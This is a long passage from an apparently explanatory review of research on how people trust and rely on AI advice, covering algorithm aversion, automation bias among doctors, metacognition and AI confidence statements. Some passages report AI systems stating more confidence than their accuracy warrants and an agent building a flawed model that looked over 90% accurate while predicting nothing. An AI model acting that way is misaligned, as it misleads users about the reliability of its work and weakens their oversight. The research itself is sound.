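In the model, though, the order of events doesn't affect the final level of trust. A user who sees two failures followed by eight successes finishes at the same level as one who sees the successes first. Real first impressions seem to last longer. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) reports that Mahsan Nourani and colleagues found that good and bad first impressions of a system affected how people relied on it and how they thought it worked. *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Based AI Automation Agents* (2023) states that a bad first impression affects later trust more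 than a good one does. It also cites a study by Tolmeijer and colleagues in which trust recovered once the system began giving correct answers.

These findings are compatible if people keep using the system. Experiments usually require participants to continue, so they see the system's later successes. Outside the laboratory, a user who gives up after two bad answers gets no further evidence, so their trust stays where it was.

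### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The best-known evidence that people judge machines harshly for errors predates chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to use information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done on their course. Some participants first saw how a statistical model performed on 15 students, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. They then had to stake a bonus on either their own next ten forecasts or the model's.

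The model's forecasts correlated with the real outcomes at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. Across five studies, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and a human's, and 610 of them saw the model do better. They were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

Confidence ratings from the first study help explain this. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, since it missed by about 23 percentiles on average, but people were mistaken to choose their own forecasts instead, which missed by about 27.

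Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. They asked 202 participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the true weight) and let them revise their guess. On average, participants moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they believed it came from other people. The result also held for forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction.

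Dietvorst and colleagues' finding of algorithm aversion and Logg and colleagues' finding of algorithm appreciation are easier to reconcile than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and, as they point out, Dietvorst's participants who had seen no results also preferred the model. People also overrate their own judgement, so they may prefer an algorithm to another person's advice but still prefer their own opinion to the algorithm's. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. It also weakened among national security professionals, who made less accurate forecasts because they discounted the algorithm.

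People's preference for AI also depends on the task. A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies by Jackson Lu, Xin Qin and colleagues, summarised in MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, found that people preferred AI only where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. They welcomed it for predicting sales but not for diagnosing skin cancer. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people, found a small average aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation. This aversion had almost disappeared in the most recent years.

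### What experiments with language models add

Recent experiments with language models also find that the preference for human advice depends on how researchers ask about it. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used moral dilemmas from a *New York Times* advice column. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% of participants said they would prefer advice from a human expert. In a second group, which read answers from the columnist and GPT-4 with the sources labelled, 53.2% preferred the columnist's. Without labels, 46.3% did.

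The large drop between the first two groups is hard to interpret because the first group said whom they would like to hear from, while the second said which answer was more useful. The small seven-point difference between labelled and unlabelled answers is a cleaner estimate of aversion to AI as a source.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real decision about how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 of a standard deviation. But the differences in average donations were not statistically significant, with £25.80 given after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice.

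People may still have followed the adviser they trusted more. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so following either would have led to much the same donation. The AI also wrote about 525 words per conversation and the human advisers about 65, so people may have rated the AI higher partly for its effort.

Neither experiment repeated the central step in Dietvorst's work, in which participants saw the model make mistakes and then chose whether to keep using it. Chatbot users also face a less rigid choice than Dietvorst's participants, who had to accept all ten of the model's forecasts or none. *The guarded engagement loop* argues that people who find errors in a language model may keep using it but change how they use it. Users quoted in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describe such changes after encountering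 invented facts. One now used ChatGPT only as a supporting tool, and another had gone back to web searches for information.

### Learning without feedback

The tally model assumes that users see every outcome immediately. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that when people learned the outcomes, their trust in an accurate AI and their own performance generally improved over time. But after following the AI to a worse answer than their own, they trusted it less and did worse on the next task. *The Confidence Equation*, from the Journal of Management Studies, describes experiments in which people estimated company credit ratings over 30 rounds and learned how accurate they and an AI had been. Their first estimates moved closer to the AI's and their accuracy rose, although they still leaned towards their own first view. Some of that gain may come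 from getting better at credit rating rather than from learning about the AI.

Much everyday advice comes with no feedback on whether it was right. A manager who follows an AI's advice to reject a job applicant never finds out how that applicant would have done. Without outcomes to judge the AI by, people's trust continues to depend on their own disposition to trust, the AI's reputation and its manner.

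Partial feedback can be worse than none, because the outcomes people notice are not a fair sample. If an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a user notices only half of its 20 errors and counts everything else as a success, the AI will seem to be right 90% of the time. A user who hears only about the failures will underestimate its accuracy.

Users who get no feedback may also be tempted to judge an AI by whether it agrees with them. In the earlier example of reliance measures, Users A and B initially agreed with the AI on 58 questions out of 100. If they treated their own answers as correct, they would think the AI was right 58% of the time, when the true figure was 80%. They would count the eight errors they shared with the AI as correct answers, and they would count its answer as an error whenever it was right and they were wrong.

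Repeated use without a clear standard can also change people's impressions of a system that has not changed. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust…*, had people review a system's work while its accuracy stayed constant. Participants thought the system was getting worse when it located objects in photographs, but better when it identified the topics of texts, where the choice of relevant words is partly a matter of opinion. This may be because people give the system the benefit of the doubt when errors are harder to establish.

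### Why general-purpose assistants are harder to learn

A user can keep a single record of how often a one-job tool succeeds, but needs a separate record for each kind of task a general-purpose assistant does, and has to work out what the kinds are. If an assistant is right 95% of the time on common questions and 50% on obscure ones, it will be right about 90% of the time for someone who asks 90 common questions and 10 obscure ones. A user who expects each answer to have a 90% chance of being right is well calibrated on average but trusts the answers to obscure questions far too much. This trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity. Ten obscure questions would also give the user little evidence of how reliable the assistant is on such questions, even if the user learned whether every answer was right.

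A single-task tool often fails in a recognisable way, and *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* suggests that people adapt more easily to repeated failures of the same type than to varied ones. A language model's answers are usually fluent whether right or wrong, and the confidence it expresses is a separate and imperfect cue. Users may also be misled if they judge an AI by what people find difficult. When a person gets an easy question wrong, we reasonably doubt them on hard ones, but an AI can fail at something simple and succeed at something difficult. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) predicted that errors on easy tasks would put people off more because they are more surprising. If so, a user might stop using an assistant even for work that it does well.

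Some users adjust their trust to the task, though not always to the AI's accuracy. One participant in the study of invented facts reported trusting the information fully when it was all right to be wrong, and 70–80% when it had to be correct. It is sensible to check more carefully when the stakes are high, but knowing the stakes doesn't help a user locate the errors.

### Recovery after failure

Trust can recover through further successes or through what the system communicates about its failure. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) lists four such strategies from robot research: apology, denial, explanation and a promise to do better. Fike and colleagues cite work by de Visser and colleagues suggesting that repairing trust may need different information from what built it.

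Han and Ko tested explanations in a second experiment, with 294 people and three rounds of simulated investment advice. In the second round, some participants received a bad recommendation and learned that it had lost money. Their trust fell sharply compared with that of people whose advice stayed accurate. Before the third round, half of those who had seen the error read an explanation of what had gone wrong and of the system's limits.

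In Han and Ko's study, trust ended at almost the same level whether or not people received an explanation. It rose from 4.50 in the first round to 4.75 in the third with an explanation, and from 4.55 to 4.73 without one. Han and Ko conclude that explanations help to repair trust, because the group that received one recovered more between the second and third rounds. But the two groups also started close together, so the larger recovery must come mainly from that group's lower score in the second round, apparently before anyone had read an explanation. A further round of advice may have been enough to restore trust.

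The experiment measured trust and intentions, so it can't show whether the explanation helped people spot the next bad recommendation. An apology alone gives no information about where a system fails. If it restores trust when the system hasn't improved, users will go back to following its bad advice as well as its good advice. An explanation of the kind of case in which the system fails could be more useful, because users could then trust it less in those cases and keep trusting it in the rest.

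## Whether people's reliance tracks the AI's accuracy

Experience can bring trust closer to an AI's real success rate, but this only improves decisions if people follow the AI's right answers and overrule its wrong ones. A rough test compares how people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help score on the same task. People who could reliably tell good advice from bad would score higher with the AI's help than either would alone. This is called complementary performance, and on average people don't achieve it.

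### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older, non-generative AI. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

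Combining people and AI beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI to begin with, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion.

One experiment tested people on two tasks, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. If the errors of person and AI were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People using the AI therefore got most of the possible gain over the better of the two alone on birds,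 but none on reviews.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. As of October 2026, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone and 0.35 below the better of people alone or AI alone. The shortfall is larger than in the earlier analysis, but this isn't evidence that people have become worse at judging advice, because the two estimates' margins of error overlap and a more accurate AI is harder to improve on, however well people judge it.

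The newer estimate has some weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which appear some time after the models they test.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, show that a good model can leave people little room to improve on its answers. They gave questions on knowledge, long documents and deception to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people. The model got 68.9% of the questions right, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9% of questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored about 78%.

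The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions where the model's confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. So the help worked mainly because people adopted the model's right answers, and it did little to help them catch wrong ones.

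### Doctors and patients

A joint score doesn't show whether people followed bad advice or ignored good advice, so some researchers plant errors in the advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

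Physicians who received unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. The errors also didn't mislead everyone. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the physicians given flawed advice still put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the altered ones. Their AI was also seriously wrong half the time, which they had little reason to expect.

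A follow-up trial from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, with the ratings derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. The ratings gave them new information about which cases to doubt, so the gain doesn't show that they became better at judging advice unaided.

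Specialists reading images can be misled more severely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were much harder to mislead, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

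Doctors also underuse good AI advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose cases with or without GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. Physicians who had GPT-4 may have scored lower than the model alone partly because of what they typed, since a chatbot can only work with the details it receives.

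In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues reported a larger gap among the public. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, working alone, identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than a control group without them. Users often left out important details when describing the situation to the models, so part of this gap had nothing to do with trust.

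Patients may also have trouble judging the advice itself. Participants in *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical chatbots, largely agreed with one another about accurate responses. Their reactions to inaccurate responses ranged from strong scepticism in some scenarios to notable agreement in others.

### Right on average, by task and case by case

These results differ partly because reliance can match an AI's accuracy overall, by type of task, or in each individual case. Shaw and Nave's experiment with GPT-4o, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), shows how much these can differ. They gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer that careful thought would correct. About two-thirds of the participants could consult the AI. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random.

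Participants consulted the AI on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people reach the same wrong answer unaided. Comparing how many puzzles people solved with and without AI is a safer way to judge its influence. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

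People are calibrated on average when they rely on an AI about as much as its overall record deserves. Dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study made too little use of an accurate AI, while people solving puzzles in Shaw and Nave's study accepted most of what they heard from an AI that was right half the time. But the dermatologists knew roughly how accurate their AI was, whereas the puzzle-solvers had to guess, and anyone who knew ChatGPT as a generally reliable tool had reason to expect better than 50%.

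Whether AI is more accurate than people depends on the task. In Xu and colleagues' data, GPT-5-mini did much better than the human majority on one broad collection of hard problems (61.6% to 29.7%) but slightly worse on one set of deception questions (81.7% to 83.3%). Users seem to vary their checking by task too, though often for reasons other than the AI's accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), twelve regular AI users said that how closely they checked depended on the stakes, their time and interest, and their confidence in the AI.

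Advice discrimination requires people to judge the AI's advice case by case, and those who come closest usually know the subject. Dissanayake and colleagues tested it with 36 people who completed Python programming tasks using a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained planted defects that passed the checks participants could run, although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. Beginners fixed 17% of theirs, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

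Subject knowledge also helps explain the result with bird photographs, which people already judged accurately without the AI. But the radiologists show that subject knowledge doesn't guarantee a similar result. Among the groups described here, only the people judging birds clearly did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone.

### Whether people know how well they are doing

People who can't spot the AI's errors might still know that their answers are uncertain and look for a second opinion. This depends on metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge and performance. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues tested it in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024) by having 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), participants scored about 3 points above a norm for the test but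 overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

In many tests, the weakest performers overestimate themselves most. When participants used AI, that pattern weakened or disappeared, perhaps because weak and strong participants submitted similar answers. People overestimate themselves without AI too, so the study doesn't show that AI caused all of the overestimation.

Shaw and Nave's experiment is better evidence because it randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. Average confidence was 77.0% with AI and 65.3% without it. People using AI averaged about 51% accuracy across the AI's right and wrong answers, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. Access to AI raised confidence by about 12 percentage points and accuracy by about 5.

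Confidence can rise even when accuracy falls. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They chose questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, they declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it.

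In the experiment that also measured confidence, access to AI raised confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Paying people for right answers and fining them for wrong ones led them to consult the AI less often and raised that share to 17%, about half the 33% that people with the same incentives achieved without AI.

The researchers designed these questions as a trap, so the results don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. When they tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but often answered the others correctly. Participants also had reason to feel surer after consulting a source they expected to be right. But it is worrying that so few of them still said "I don't know", when there was no penalty for saying so and they had no way to check the answer.

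The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were similarly confident in faulty work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed a silent defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed another rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task they got right. Users may therefore learn more by asking themselves how carefully they checked the work than how sure they are of it.

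Making an AI agent's work easier to check can raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better.

### When trust and reliance come apart

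If people's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of their work, their trust in the AI may be too. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave. The data did not record who had left, so the participants had to construct a substitute for that information.

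Unless directed otherwise, the agent tended to build the substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions. This made the model look more than 90% accurate even though it had predicted nothing. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw without noticing it. Four of the 11 were among the more expert participants.

Participants who reported more trust in AI and more comfort delegating to it finished more confident in their work (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was not detectably more complete or valid. With only 20 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect. More expert participants also tended to trust the agent more, which makes the effects of trust and expertise hard to separate.

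People also didn't delegate the way they said they did. On a five-point scale of human involvement, less expert participants rated themselves about one point higher than the researchers who watched them work rated them. The experts' estimates were about right on average. Participants were rating their usual work, so some of the mismatch may come from the unfamiliar task. Still, a questionnaire would have overstated how closely the novices were supervising the agent.

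The eight computer science students interviewed in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* used AI heavily despite distrusting it. They trusted teaching assistants and instructors but avoided asking them for help because they feared looking incompetent. They could use AI privately and at any time. One student said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

In that study, though, "reliance" means turning to the AI, not necessarily accepting what it says. One student admitted using it more than was wise, but also said it was possible to check its answers in private. Using the AI heavily while trusting it little could be sensible if the student does check. The interviews show that convenience and embarrassment affect whom people ask, but they don't show how well the students tell right answers from wrong ones.

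### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

Benk and Sokol, who gave the example of the lost hiker, argue that researchers have overemphasized calibrated trust. In their view, deciding whether to trust an AI means deciding whether to delegate a choice, and delegation is only one way of handling uncertainty. A person can also follow a rule, take a small step and see what happens, or wait. Studies that offer only "accept" or "reject" leave out these options.

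Benk and Sokol also argue that researchers can judge whether trust is calibrated only if there is a stable fact about how good the advice is. But talking to an AI about changing careers may change what a person wants, and the advice may look good partly for that reason. They would rather have AI help people work out their goals and options, as well as choose among them.

Jessica Hullman and colleagues argue that without a decision-theoretic framework like Guo and colleagues', studies can describe what people do but can't rigorously show that they chose badly. Benk and Sokol reply that this standard excludes the open-ended decisions that matter most.

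The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Benk and Sokol accept calibrated trust as a goal for well-defined problems, and open-ended decisions contain well-defined parts too. When an AI advises someone to change careers, for example, its claims about salaries and entry requirements can be checked, even though nobody can mark the advice itself right or wrong. A person who believes false claims will probably choose worse. An AI that helps someone frame a decision can also leave out an important option, so the user still has to judge how far to depend on it. Calibrated trust is therefore necessary for using advice well in open-ended decisions, but not sufficient.

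### As errors become rarer

The more accurate an AI is, the more often it pays to accept everything it says. Suppose a user checks every answer and catches 60% of the AI's errors, replacing each with the right answer. The user also sometimes rejects a right answer by mistake. Checking improves accuracy only if the errors caught outnumber the right answers lost:

| AI accuracy | Errors in 1,000 answers | Errors caught | Share of right answers the user can reject before checking lowers accuracy |
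|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 120 | 15% |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 0.6% |

When an AI is right 99% of the time, even a skilled checker who is slightly too suspicious will do worse than someone who copies every answer. People who are bad at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones can benefit from a much less accurate AI. On Shaw and Nave's figures, access to AI would raise average accuracy if the AI was right more than about 36% of the time, assuming people used it the same way whatever its accuracy.

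When errors are rare, users also get less practice at finding them and have less reason to look. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular users, one of whom described checking an AI's work at first and then becoming "mindless" once it seemed good. In their programming experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

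This suggests that alertness fades quickly, but the second figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants were no better at fixing silent defects after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%). The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment also saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones, which may have made them less watchful. No comparison group saw wrong suggestions from the start, so the experiment can't show how much those ten cases mattered.

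*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) provides more direct evidence on rarity. People labeling images missed a larger share of the target images when those images were rarer. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but in one experiment it increased misses when only 10% of the images were targets. The labelers weren't checking an AI's advice, but they too were looking for something rare. If the same holds for AI errors, adding more reviewers may not solve the problem.

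Better models can reduce the total harm even while people become less vigilant in supervising them. If an AI's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, and the share of errors its users catch falls from 60% to 10%, the errors that get through fall from 80 in 1,000 answers to 18. But the remaining errors may be harder to catch, since many will be on questions that people can't answer either. In Xu and colleagues' data, the human majority was right on fewer than a third of the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong.

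The case for checking then depends on how much harm an error does. If accepting a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the user in the table could reject up to 12% of the right answers from a 99% accurate AI and still do less harm than by accepting every answer. That could justify checking a drug dose from an AI even if one would accept a recipe from it without checking.

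## How an AI's stated confidence affects reliance

Checking every answer takes time and can lower accuracy once an AI's errors are rare. People would do better if they knew which answers to check, and an AI could help by signalling when it is unsure. This can improve a decision only if the signal reflects the AI's real chance of being right, and the user interprets it correctly and responds usefully.

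Any of these steps can fail. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about the year a law took effect. It may state the year without expressing any doubt. If it writes "I believe it was 1974", one user may read this as a warning and another as politeness. A user who takes the warning seriously may still write down 1974 because they have no other source.

### What calibrated confidence means

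Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the AI is right. Of 100 answers that an AI gives at 90% confidence, about 90 should be right. If only 75 are right, the AI is overconfident, and if 98 are right, it is underconfident. (Calibrated trust, by contrast, describes the user. Someone can have calibrated trust in an overconfident AI by discounting its claims.)

To measure calibration, researchers usually group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy:

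calibration error = average gap between stated confidence and share of right answers, weighted by the size of each group

An AI can have a low calibration error and still give its user no way to find its mistakes. If it is right on 70 of 100 questions, it could attach "70% confident" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated. Its user would know how far to trust it in general, but not which 30 answers to reject. Another AI with the same accuracy might state 90% confidence on 50 answers and 50% on the other 50, and be right on 45 of the first group and 25 of the second. It is equally well calibrated, but its user also knows that 25 of the 30 errors are among the low-confidence answers.

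The area under the curve (AUC) measures this difference. It is the probability that the AI states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AI that states 70% throughout scores 0.5, and the other scores about 0.74.

### From the model's estimate to the user's

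The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers give some useful information about whether the answer it gives is right, but chatbot users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches users in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

In one study, researchers asked GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o trivia questions, and recorded the probability each model assigned to its own answers. They then showed the answers, with the models' explanations, to 122 people, who estimated the chance that each answer was right.

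| Model | AUC of the model's own probabilities | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People could barely tell the models' right answers from wrong ones, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The size of the overestimate depends partly on the questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. Easier questions would have left less room to overestimate. All three models are also old now, and people may overestimate current ones by a different amount.

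In a second experiment, 179 other people saw answers that began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence followed the wording, as it should. It also rose with length, although the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. (Whether the content of an explanation can help people catch errors is a separate question.)

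Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's own probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and more accurately separated right answers from wrong ones. The result is promising, but it comes from a simulation built from selected cases, and no participant used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence throughout.

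Matched wording improved participants' estimates but did not make their final answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because most participants knew too little to replace an answer they doubted. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants who chose a different answer from the model's were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's text may sound more confident than its probabilities warrant. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model may also produce text that fits an answer it has already given. They did not test either idea.

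### How people interpret confidence

Small changes in wording can have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues recorded how often people relied on an answer, in a simulated trivia task, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
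| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean much the same to most speakers, yet they differ here by 32 percentage points. Some of that difference may be chance, since the percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. The difference between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to explain by chance.

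People disagree about what a confidence percentage refers to, even though numbers look more exact than words. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users and showed them chatbot answers with confidence labels or percentages. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so the user didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

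Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and most participants also saw a marker of high or low confidence. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the marker affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small.

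Two differences between the studies may explain why confidence had a small effect here and a large one in the trivia task. In the trivia task, people had little besides the phrase to go on, whereas the screenshots contained a full answer that people could judge for themselves, and the marker was a small addition to it. The outcomes also differed, since Warren and colleagues measured opinions of an answer and Zhou and colleagues measured reliance.

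After giving their ratings, participants learned whether the chatbot had been right. Their trust rose by 0.45 points on average if it was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The confidence marker made much less difference. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence marker and 0.41 after a low one. Users' reactions alone may therefore give developers little reason to correct overconfidence.

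Users also want to know an AI's confidence more for some subjects than for others. In a survey of 1,000 AI users by the same researchers, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, but only 58% said so for relationship and family advice. Among the least common ways of checking an answer was asking the chatbot how confident it was.

### What hedging does to decisions

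*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment on how hedging affects what people do. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Some worked without AI, while the rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four right and four wrong. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

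| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without AI answered most accurately, which is unsurprising because the AI was right only half the time.

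The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others, and the gain must have come from greater caution. When the AI was wrong, people who never saw hedges answered correctly 33% of the time. In the first-person group, the figure was 52% when the AI hedged and 44% when it did not, so hedges on some answers may have made people warier of the rest. They also reported searching the web more often after a hedge (34% of the time, against 23%).

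Unlike the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study, these people could look for a better answer when they doubted the AI. Their caution also did little harm, since they still answered correctly 89% of the time when the AI was right but hedged. With a more accurate AI, the same caution would prevent fewer mistakes and waste more time.

### The cost of bad calibration

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI's stated confidence while keeping its accuracy the same. They asked 126 people, in three groups, to say whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered both before and after seeing the AI's answer and confidence score. Alone, they were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70%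 for another and 80% for the third.

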